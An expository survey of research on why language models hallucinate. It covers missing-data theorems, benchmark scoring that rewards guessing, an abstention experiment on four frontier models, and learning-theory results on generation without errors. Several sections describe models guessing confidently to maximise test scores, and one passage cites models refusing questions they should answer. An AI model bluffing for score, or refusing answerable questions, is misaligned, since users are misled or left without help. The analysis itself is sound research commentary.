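Kalai and colleagues say their analysis shows that adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not resolve most hallucinations. In the birthday example, suppose the source responds with "I don't know" 30% of the time and with the right date 70% of the time. A calibrated model that was never trained on the date will also abstain 30% of the time and spread the remaining 70% over all 365 dates. Its error rate is about 0.698, just above the theorem's minimum of about 0.6945. The people who wrote "I don't know" did so because they didn't know, but the model copies how often they abstained,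 which is unrelated to whether it has learned the date.

Kalai and colleagues headed one passage of the preprint "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". They describe a program that never hallucinates, which uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to anything outside its range. "Inevitable" needs qualifying even for base models, because one that matched its source perfectly would be calibrated and make no errors. However, training such a model would take a prohibitive amount of data.

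### Facts that appear once

Theorem 3 applies the reduction to arbitrary facts. Each prompt has one correct answer, which nature picks at random from a list of possible answers, independently of all other prompts. For each prompt, the source gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise abstains. The singleton rate now counts only prompts that appear with an answer exactly once, and N is the number of training examples. Whatever the method of training, with a probability of at least 99%,

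error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues shows why the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 is useful. Like the 2024 proof, it treats an unseen birthday as if it were chosen at random after training has ended. Suppose the classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates, or 20%. It then has an 80% chance of rejecting the right date, and on average it accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Right and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is half of 80% plus half of 20%, or 50%. The rate would still be 50% if the classifier accepted 300 dates or none. Doubling 50% gives 100%, so the bound includes the full probability of meeting an unanswered prompt. The singleton rate is an estimate of that probability.

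The term with the square root allows for bad luck, since the singleton rate may be a poor estimate and some guesses may happen to be right. Its size depends heavily on the amount of data. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20 and a δ of zero, the figures are:

| Training examples | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | vacuous (−0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
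| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |

With 10,000 examples, as Miao and Kearns used for their simplest models, the bound is informative only if the singleton rate is above about 0.91. Small experiments can therefore show whether errors rise with the singleton rate, but they can hardly test this formula. With a large corpus, the bound is quite close to the lowest error rate a calibrated method can achieve. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method that memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise guesses evenly. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 0.201 with 99% probability, so the best possible calibrated method has an error rate between 0.18 and 0.201.

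Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one is also only slightly weaker when stated with high confidence. With a million examples, lowering the confidence to 90% would reduce the square-root term only from 0.12 to 0.10.

### When the model is the problem

A model can also err about things that its training data settle completely. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which choose each word based only on the two words before it. Given the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a model should continue with "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it is equally likely to write "her mind" after either prompt. If it writes "her mind" 70% of the time and "his mind" the rest, it will be wrong in 30% of the sentences about her and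 70% of those about him. When both prompts are equally common, its error rate is 50%, and more training text would not lower it.

Theorem 4 generalises this to questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain. Take all the models that a given design allows, with every possible setting of their internal numbers, and turn each into a classifier using any threshold you like. Let "opt" be the lowest misclassification rate among all these classifiers. If each question has at least C possible answers, then

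error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt.

For the trigram example, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the minimum is 1/2, as we found directly.

The proof by Kalai and colleagues chooses the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier's chance of accepting an answer equals the model's probability for it. If a model answers a two-way question correctly 70% of the time, the classifier rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one 30% of the time each. Its average misclassification rate is therefore 30%, the same as the model's error rate, and at least one threshold must do no worse than this average. With many possible answers, any particular wrong answer has little probability, so the misclassification rate falls to about half of the error rate and the factor in the formula rises from 1 towards 2.

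This theorem has no δ, so it applies to post-trained assistants as much as to base models. But it covers only questions the model must answer.

The preprint's modern example is letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that V3 was a poor model for this task. A likely reason is that these systems receive the word as the four pieces D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters, a problem that R1 gets around by writing the letters out.

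The explanation is convincing for letter counting, where one model succeeds and a similar one fails. It is less informative in general, because Kalai and colleagues calculate opt for trigram models but not for DeepSeek-V3 or any other modern network. Without that value, we cannot use Theorem 4 to predict how often such a network will err. "Poor model" may then become a label for any errors that the missing data don't explain.

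### Invented citations

This matters most for made-up references to books and articles. The 2024 theorem could not explain these because most real references appear many times, and Theorem 3 has the same difficulty. Kalai and colleagues again expect references to have a low singleton rate, but they concede that references have been a prominent source of hallucinations.

As Kalai and colleagues say, this doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which gives only a minimum, but it means that the theorem doesn't explain one of the errors that people most want explained. They suggest poor models as the cause, and remark that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles filled from the same training data. This is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis, because they report neither how often references appear in a real corpus nor a value of opt for references. Researchers with access to a training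 corpus could test part of it by checking whether models also garble references that appear dozens of times.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain the gap differently. If we count every claim absent from the training data as false and allow the model to decline, missing data can't explain its errors, because the model only has to remember what it has read. Yet Guo and Li cite experiments in which models that can abstain still state falsehoods confidently, and also refuse questions they should answer. They attribute such errors to limited memory, which would fit the case of references better than singletons do.

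### Assumptions and objections

Theorems 1 to 3, like the 2024 theorem, assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real text. Das and Srivastava similarly remark that the 2024 framework's conclusions should hold, and perhaps become stronger, in more realistic settings. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither is part of the theorems.

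Theorem 2 also assumes that the training data consist of dialogues whose prompts have the same distribution as those the model will later receive. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and again say that one may expect even higher error rates when it fails. This can happen with their example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and can mislead some models. But a mismatch can also lower the error rate. If the training text is full of obituaries of people mentioned nowhere else, while users ask mostly about celebrities, the singleton rate will overstate how often those users get a wrong birthday. Applying the singleton rate to a chatbot therefore requires knowing what its users ask.

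The division into valid texts and errors is also crude for long responses. Suppose a model writes biographies with 20 facts each and gets each fact right 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 64% of the biographies will contain at least one falsehood, and each of these counts as an error, just as a completely false biography does. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that degrees of hallucination would be more natural here. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes scoring each text on several scales, so that the score can reflect how bad an error is. The reduction also cannot represent errors that depend on things found in neither the prompt nor the response, as when a user asks about phones, means landlines and receives an answer about mobiles.

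In a Substack essay, Russ Abbott objects that OpenAI's blog post on the work of Kalai and colleagues confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements, and that the post claims on that basis to have found the source of hallucinations. The mathematics is free of this confusion. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that next-word prediction optimises plausibility, not correctness, and their reduction starts from texts that are already plausible. Abbott's objection to the claim about the source is stronger. Theorem 1 connects a model's error rate to the misclassification rate of a classifier built from the same model, but a high misclassification rate must itself be explained. The cause is missing data for unseen birthdays and a two-word window for trigram models. For invented citations, Kalai and colleagues have so far only suggested a cause.

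## Why do hallucinations survive later training?

The theorems about missing data give a useful minimum error rate only for models that are nearly calibrated, as base models tend to be. Companies then post-train the base model, partly to reduce its false statements. Researchers have found many techniques that help, but the finished assistants still state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give a second explanation, which has little to do with learning theory. They argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing, so developers end up with models that guess.

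### The case for always guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In OpenAI's blog post, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will state about 3,640 falsehoods but still rank above a model that always abstains, because it will score about 10 points.

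The general version is Observation 1 in the *Nature* paper. A test-taker knows the question and the possible responses, but not which of them the grader will accept. It can have any beliefs about that, as long as it is sure that the grader accepts at least one response and gives abstentions zero. The expected score of a guess is then the probability, by the test-taker's own beliefs, that the guess is right. A probability can't be negative, so no guess has a lower expected score than abstaining. At least one guess has a higher expected score, because there are finitely many responses and they can't all have zero probability if the test-taker is sure that at least one is right.

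Unlike the pretraining theorem, this argument doesn't depend on how the model learned, so it also covers models that can search the web. Search leaves a model unsure about fewer questions, but when it finds nothing, guessing still scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Search will never answer some questions, such as when someone was born if they never published their birthday.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

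Kalai and colleagues checked how common this kind of scoring is in ten benchmarks that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These include science exams, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. On SWE-bench, a patch that doesn't work gets the same score as an admission that the model found no solution.

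The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing hallucinations. This inference rests on the grading instructions, though, and Kalai and colleagues didn't measure how the graders apply them.

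The survey covers few benchmarks, but they are influential, and Google and OpenAI feature many of them in their reports on new models. Some tests do reward abstention, but they rarely make it onto the main leaderboards. For example, one benchmark on social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that one can't know.

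### A price for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence t, we set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

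L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, the expected score for answering at 80% confidence is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% confidence, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The incentive is the same if wrong answers lose no points and "I don't know" earns t points. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

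Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer reverses their order. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, both below the zero that a program would get by always answering "I don't know."

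No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because inventing a lift's capacity limit could be dangerous, while inventing an acronym's meaning does little harm. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose telling the model in each test question how its answer will be scored, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, the model could be told that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. They also want the established benchmarks to adopt such rubrics, because they think a separate hallucination test has little influence if developers still compete on dozens of other tests that reward guessing.

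The researchers tested the idea on two small models. When the prompt contained only the SimpleQA question, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The researchers then told both models to make their best guess, with no penalty for errors. GPT-5-mini now answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% wrongly, and got more right than o4-mini, which answered 20.2% correctly.

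GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When instructed to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but the share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly 9% of the added guesses were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without the instruction.

### Four frontier models and a consistency check

The main experiment in the *Nature* paper tests whether scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The technique was a consistency check in which a model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree.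 If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

The researchers scored the models with and without the check. In the closed-rubric condition, the models saw only the question. In the open-rubric condition, the prompt also explained the scoring. These are the average scores per question, first without the check and then with it:

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
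|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The closed-rubric scores come from one set of answers scored in two ways, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. The check cut this share from 44% (0.49 − 0.05) to 14% for GPT-5, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. But every model also lost some right answers, because the check sometimes threw away a pair that contained one. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two-thirds.

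With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty the researchers tried, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because they changed the technique there. The prompt ruled out abstaining, so each model chose the better of its two answers instead of answering "I don't know". This is sensible in an exam that rewards guessing, but it doesn't make abstention compatible with high accuracy. At a penalty of 1, the check improved scores even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so most of the change in incentives comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it.

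Stating the penalty changed how the models behaved. At a penalty of 1 and without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. But they didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

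In this experiment, the researchers gave already trained models different prompts and scored the answers. They found that one way of scoring favours the check and another penalises it, which is relevant to a developer deciding whether to adopt the check. They did not train any models, so they did not test whether training under the new scoring would reduce hallucination.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

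The argument has already influenced at least one benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper by Declan Jackson and three colleagues, cites it as a reason to penalise wrong guesses. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark. According to the company's *AA-Omniscience* page, the original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly.

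The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand because it leaves out correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) defined it at the launch as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. A model that answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 20 right and 40 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of only 50%, although it states four times as many falsehoods.

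One can also divide the wrong answers by all the questions, as OpenAI does for SimpleQA, or by the answers the model actually gave. The last figure is the most useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. The table gives all three. Figures that a source doesn't publish are calculated from the others, so they are approximate.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of all responses that were not correct |
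|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from scores Artificial Analysis published in April 2026, when that model had the highest accuracy but only the third-highest net score. The last two rows come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in that version, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Someone could truthfully report that Fable 5.1 hallucinates 22%, 24% or 69% of the time.

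A model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer few questions correctly. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues had predicted something like this in the blog post, where they wrote that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. In their example, a model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out how sure it is. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because otherwise its net score would be in the top three.

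None of these figures measures the error rate in everyday use, because the questions are meant to be hard. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

### Do leaderboards keep hallucination alive?

Observation 1 describes how a test-taker can maximize its expected score. The conclusion that leaderboards cause hallucinations to persist also requires assuming that developers let these scores shape their models, and that different scoring would lead them to build models that hallucinate less. Neither assumption is a mathematical claim. In the blog post, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives.

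Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, network designs and training methods. This is believable, given how prominently companies advertise the scores, but they rely mostly on general knowledge of the industry and don't measure the influence. Part of post-training also consists of problems with checkable answers. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, Observation 1 applies to the reward itself, and training would encourage guessing directly, even if no leaderboard existed. Better leaderboards would then help only if developers changed their rewards too.

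Developers also don't simply maximise accuracy. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it declined half of the questions on SimpleQA and was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini. GPT-5.5, however, answered almost everything.

Google's recent models are perhaps the best evidence that developers can do much better when they try. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 in late 2025, the best of 40 models, only four of which scored above zero. Its accuracy was 56% in Artificial Analysis's April 2026 table, so it probably got about 43% of the questions wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a net score of 33 in the same table and was no more accurate, so it got at most about 23% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 5% wrong.

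The share of right answers has hardly changed over this period, though the newer questions are harder, so the models' knowledge may have grown more than the figures suggest. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, which means the models could make fewer errors without knowing more. This fits the incentive account, because a well-known benchmark had started to penalise wrong answers. But Google may have been responding to its customers, or may have found a better training method, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

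The incentives on one major leaderboard have also changed since then. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. According to the researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, as measured by the company's hallucination rate. The remaining 85% comes from other tests. If a model has 60% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate, one more guess raises its index score only if the guess is at least about two-thirds likely to be right.

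A more direct test of the incentive account would be to train two copies of the same base model, penalise wrong answers in only one, and compare how often each states falsehoods when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty. This still wouldn't show how much leaderboards influence what companies do.

### Objections to the proposal

Wei Xing objected in The Conversation in 2025 that users dislike models that decline to answer. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to build models that guess even if every benchmark penalised errors, and leaderboards would be only part of the explanation. One reply is that a model can do more than bluff or refuse. It can ask what the user meant, leave out a doubtful detail or say "I would guess". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring, which recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, doesn't handle such responses.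 Another reply is that users would meet far fewer refusals than the benchmarks suggest, because most people don't ask questions chosen for being hard. Market research could measure how many refusals they would tolerate.

Xing also objected that estimating uncertainty takes computing time. The consistency check does, since it needs two answers and a comparison where an ordinary chatbot needs one answer. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the four-model experiment cost $2,778.56. But a model can also learn to abstain without a second attempt, as GPT-5-mini did on 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The objection is stronger where a model's first answer is a poor guide to its reliability. Without the second answer, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate would have stayed at 30% instead of falling to 20%.

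A more serious difficulty is that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic in this way. A model could follow every stated penalty, score very well on open-rubric tests, and still present guesses as facts when a user asks a question without stating a penalty. A developer could add a default threshold to the model's standing instructions, but would then have to use the same threshold for questions about acronyms and lifts. Tests could instead measure whether models can estimate, without being told, how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues mention this possibility but note that the harms are hard to assess.

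Penalties also help only if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A model that could do this perfectly would never have a negative expected score, because it would abstain whenever answering would lose points on average. All four frontier models scored below zero at the higher penalties, so they can't do it perfectly. But the consistency check shows that they have some ability. It removed 30 percentage points of wrong answers from GPT-5's results and only 7 points of right ones, because a model's answers tend to vary more when it is making them up. Errors remained on between 9% and 20% of all questions, depending on the model. In most of these, the model gave two wrong answers and judged them to be consistent, so asking it a third time probably wouldn't catch many of them.

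## Can a model avoid every error and still say most of what is true?

The consistency check reduced wrong answers in all four frontier models, but each model also lost some right answers. A line of research that began long before chatbots examines a very favourable case, in which a learner receives endless valid text and eventually sees every valid statement. Even this learner, which can always stop making errors, can often do so only by leaving out part of what is true. How serious the loss is depends heavily on the measure used.

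### Naming the language

In this field, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or all true statements. Hallucination means producing a string outside that set. Replacing the strings with whole numbers makes the examples easier and doesn't change the mathematics.

In 1967, Mark Gold studied whether a learner can work out a language from valid strings alone. An adversary secretly picks a language from a list that the learner also has. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but it must eventually reveal every string. After each string, the learner names a language from the list without being told whether it is right. It succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are correct from some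 point on.

Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for every integer n, the set "n and up". The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2, 3. If it continued this way forever, the language would be "0 and up", so the learner must eventually guess that. When it does, the adversary reveals −1 and then carries on upwards. Now the learner must eventually guess "−1 and up", and the adversary responds with −2. If this never ends, every integer appears, so the language was "all integers" and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times.

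Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists a learner can master. Roughly, each language needs a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any smaller language on the list, where "smaller" means being a proper part of the original language. In the example, "all integers" has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers has a lowest member, and if that is −40, then "−40 and up" contains the whole set. Few interesting lists meet Angluin's condition. Even the list of regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, does not meet it.

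### Valid strings from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the game but changed the learner's task. The learner must produce a string from the language that the adversary hasn't yet revealed, rather than name the language. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages, meaning that all its outputs are valid from some point on.

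This result was surprising after decades of negative ones, but it is easy to see in the integer example. The learner can always answer with one more than the largest number it has seen. That number is valid whichever language the adversary picked, so the learner doesn't need to know which.

Most lists offer no such shortcut. An obvious method, choosing the first language on the list that fits the examples, can fail. Suppose "all integers" comes first and the adversary picked "0 and up". Every valid example also fits "all integers", so the learner will keep choosing it and may at any time answer −7, which is outside the adversary's language.

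Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm favours smaller languages instead. At step t, it looks at the first t languages on the list and keeps those that contain every example so far. A kept language is critical if it lies entirely inside every kept language before it, and the algorithm generates from the last critical one. Suppose the list runs "all integers", "0 and up", "−1 and up", "1 and up", "−2 and up", "2 and up" and so on, and the lowest example so far is 3. "−1 and up" is not critical, because it doesn't lie inside "0 and up". Once the algorithm reaches "3 and up", that is the last critical language, and it is a safe choice.

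For the general case, suppose the true language is tenth on the list. Any of the nine languages before it that lacks one of its strings is eventually eliminated, because the adversary must reveal that string at some point. After that, every earlier language that remains contains the true language, so the true language is critical and stays critical. Each critical language lies inside the critical ones before it, so the last one is either the true language or a part of it. Everything the algorithm generates is then valid, although the learner cannot tell that it has reached this point.

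The result is compatible with the theorems about calibration and missing data. Those theorems concern a model that matches the probabilities of its source after a finite amount of training, whereas this learner can output any valid string and train for as long as necessary.

A chatbot can't choose its subject so freely, because users supply the prompt. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore extended the result to prompts, provided that every language on the list contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt.

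### The loss of breadth

If the adversary's language is "all integers", the algorithm in the example eventually generates only from sets such as "−40 and up". It makes no errors, but at every stage it leaves out infinitely many negative numbers. Programs trained to generate images used to have a similar problem, called mode collapse, in which they produced a few kinds of picture well and never produced the rest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner that avoids errors must give up breadth in this way.

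Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered with a version of the game in which the examples are drawn at random from the language. In their definitions, a trained generator can produce any string to which it gives a probability above zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can produce every valid string outside its training data approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. It is consistent if the chance that it can produce an invalid string approaches 0.

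They proved that no generator can achieve both full breadth and freedom from errors for any list that fails Gold's test, provided that a program can determine which strings the generator can produce. Models that write one token at a time meet this requirement. They later removed the requirement in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) and showed that full breadth without errors is possible exactly when Angluin's condition holds. This link to identification makes sense because a generator that can produce all of a language and nothing else has in effect identified it.

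Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, using a weaker requirement. After some point, the generator must be able to run without further examples. It may still make a finite number of errors, but its output, together with everything it has already seen or produced, must cover the language.

The integer list rules this out too. While the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on, a successful generator must reach a stage where, if left to run, it would produce only finitely many numbers below 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues until the generator would produce only finitely many numbers below −1, then does the same with −2, −3 and so on. Over the whole game the adversary reveals every integer, but at each of these stages the generator would have missed infinitely many of them.

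One can relax the demand in another way and let the generator miss a finite number of valid strings, as long as it makes no errors. Kalavasis and colleagues found that this helps with some lists:

| Languages on the list | Name the language | Produce only valid strings | Produce all valid strings, no errors | Miss finitely many, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 1, of 2, of 3, … | yes | yes | yes | yes |
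| All integers; all integers except one | no | yes | no | yes |
| All integers; "n and up" for each n | no | yes | no | no |

With the multiples, the learner only has to find the greatest common divisor of the examples. When at most one integer is missing, it can output only numbers further and further from zero. It will eventually pass the missing integer, having skipped only finitely many others. But no learner can meet even this relaxed requirement for the regular languages. Human languages are far more complex than these, so Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is largely unavoidable.

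That conclusion depends on treating all probabilities above zero the same. An ordinary language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every string, unless its developers cut off the unlikely ones. Such a model has breadth but is inconsistent, even if all its falsehoods together come up once in a trillion answers. A model that omits a single true statement lacks full breadth. The theorem therefore gives no error rate, and it doesn't rule out a model whose errors and omissions are both too rare to matter. Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open question how much of a language's probability a generator must miss if it is allowed to hallucinate at a given rate.

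### How large a share can a learner cover?

Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei introduced a way to measure degrees of breadth in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They list the language's strings in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first N the learner produces over the whole game, then let N grow. The lower density is, roughly, the level this share stays above in the long run.

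Kleinberg and Wei report in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm can have a density of zero. But *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every countable list, a learner can stop making errors and still reach a lower density of 1/2, which is the most any algorithm can guarantee.

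The limit of 1/2 comes from giving the learner credit only for strings it produces before the adversary reveals them, not from hallucination. If the adversary nearly always reveals the earliest string that neither side has named, it takes at least half of any long opening stretch, even against a learner that knows the language perfectly. By this measure, a learner that starts without knowing the language can guarantee as much breadth as one that does, which is a far more encouraging result than the earlier ones.

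However, this measure depends on an arbitrary choice of order. If the integers are listed as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, half of them are non-negative. If nine negative numbers follow each non-negative one, only a tenth are non-negative. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that the order determines which strings count as early or important. True statements have no natural order, so "half of what is true" has no fixed meaning.

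A model can also have a high density and still leave large gaps. Suppose a model skips 10 statements after the thousandth, 100 after the millionth, 1,000 after the billionth and so on. The skipped share shrinks towards zero, so the density is 1, but the gaps keep getting longer. *Validity, Sparse Holes* therefore also considers local density, which is measured over every long stretch of statements, not only those that start from the beginning. The guarantee doesn't carry over to local density, which can be forced down to zero if the strings form a grid with two or more dimensions, even when the list contains a single language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) treats the two densities as different interpretations of what it means to generate broadly.

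How much breadth a learner can gain by tolerating errors depends on the family of languages it is learning from, and sometimes it can gain none. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for one family, the density stays at zero whatever error rate one allows. More generally, for any error rate above zero and any density up to 1/2, there is a family for which these are the lowest possible error rate and the highest possible density. The languages in such a family cannot be numbered in a list, because every family that can be listed allows a density of 1/2 with no lasting errors.

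### What false examples add

In all these games, the learner sees only valid strings. Gold also studied a learner that receives invalid strings, labelled as such, and found that it can identify the language for every countable list. The obvious method that failed earlier now works. If the adversary picked "0 and up", the label "−1 is not in the language" rules out "all integers". Any wrong language differs from the true one in at least one string, and the label on that string rules the wrong language out. The first language that fits all the labels is therefore eventually the right one, and the learner can then generate all of it without errors.

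Kalavasis and colleagues reasonably take this as theoretical support for post-training, in which people mark some of a model's answers as bad. But the theorem assumes that labels eventually settle every difference between the candidates, while human raters see only a tiny fraction of what a model could say. How much a label helps also depends on the kind of fact. The label on −1 eliminates infinitely many candidates, whereas learning that someone was not born on 3 May leaves 364 other dates.

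Labelled falsehoods also matter for detection. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), by Karbasi and colleagues, considers a detector that studies examples from an unknown language and must decide whether a model produces anything outside it. The paper proves that this is as hard as identifying the language. Detection is impossible for most lists of candidate languages if the detector learns only from correct examples, but it is possible for every countable list if the detector also learns from incorrect statements labelled as such.

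The integer example shows the difficulty. Suppose the model can produce any integer, and the detector has seen 0, 1, 2 and 3. The model makes no errors if the language is "all integers", but it hallucinates if the language is "0 and up". The adversary can mislead the detector the same way it misled Gold's learner, by revealing another negative number each time the detector decides that the model hallucinates.

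This result concerns a detector that must eventually be right about every language on the list and has never seen a labelled falsehood, so it doesn't prove that hallucination detectors can't work. Developers can supply labelled falsehoods, and a detector that catches nine errors in ten would be valuable even though it fails the theorem's standard.

### When two candidates are too many

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner has the advantage of a list that is certain to contain the truth. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, studied learning without that advantage. They proved that training data alone cannot guarantee a model that doesn't hallucinate, even if all the data are true and the learner has only two candidate models to choose from. Das and Srivastava point out that this result doesn't require the model to be calibrated.

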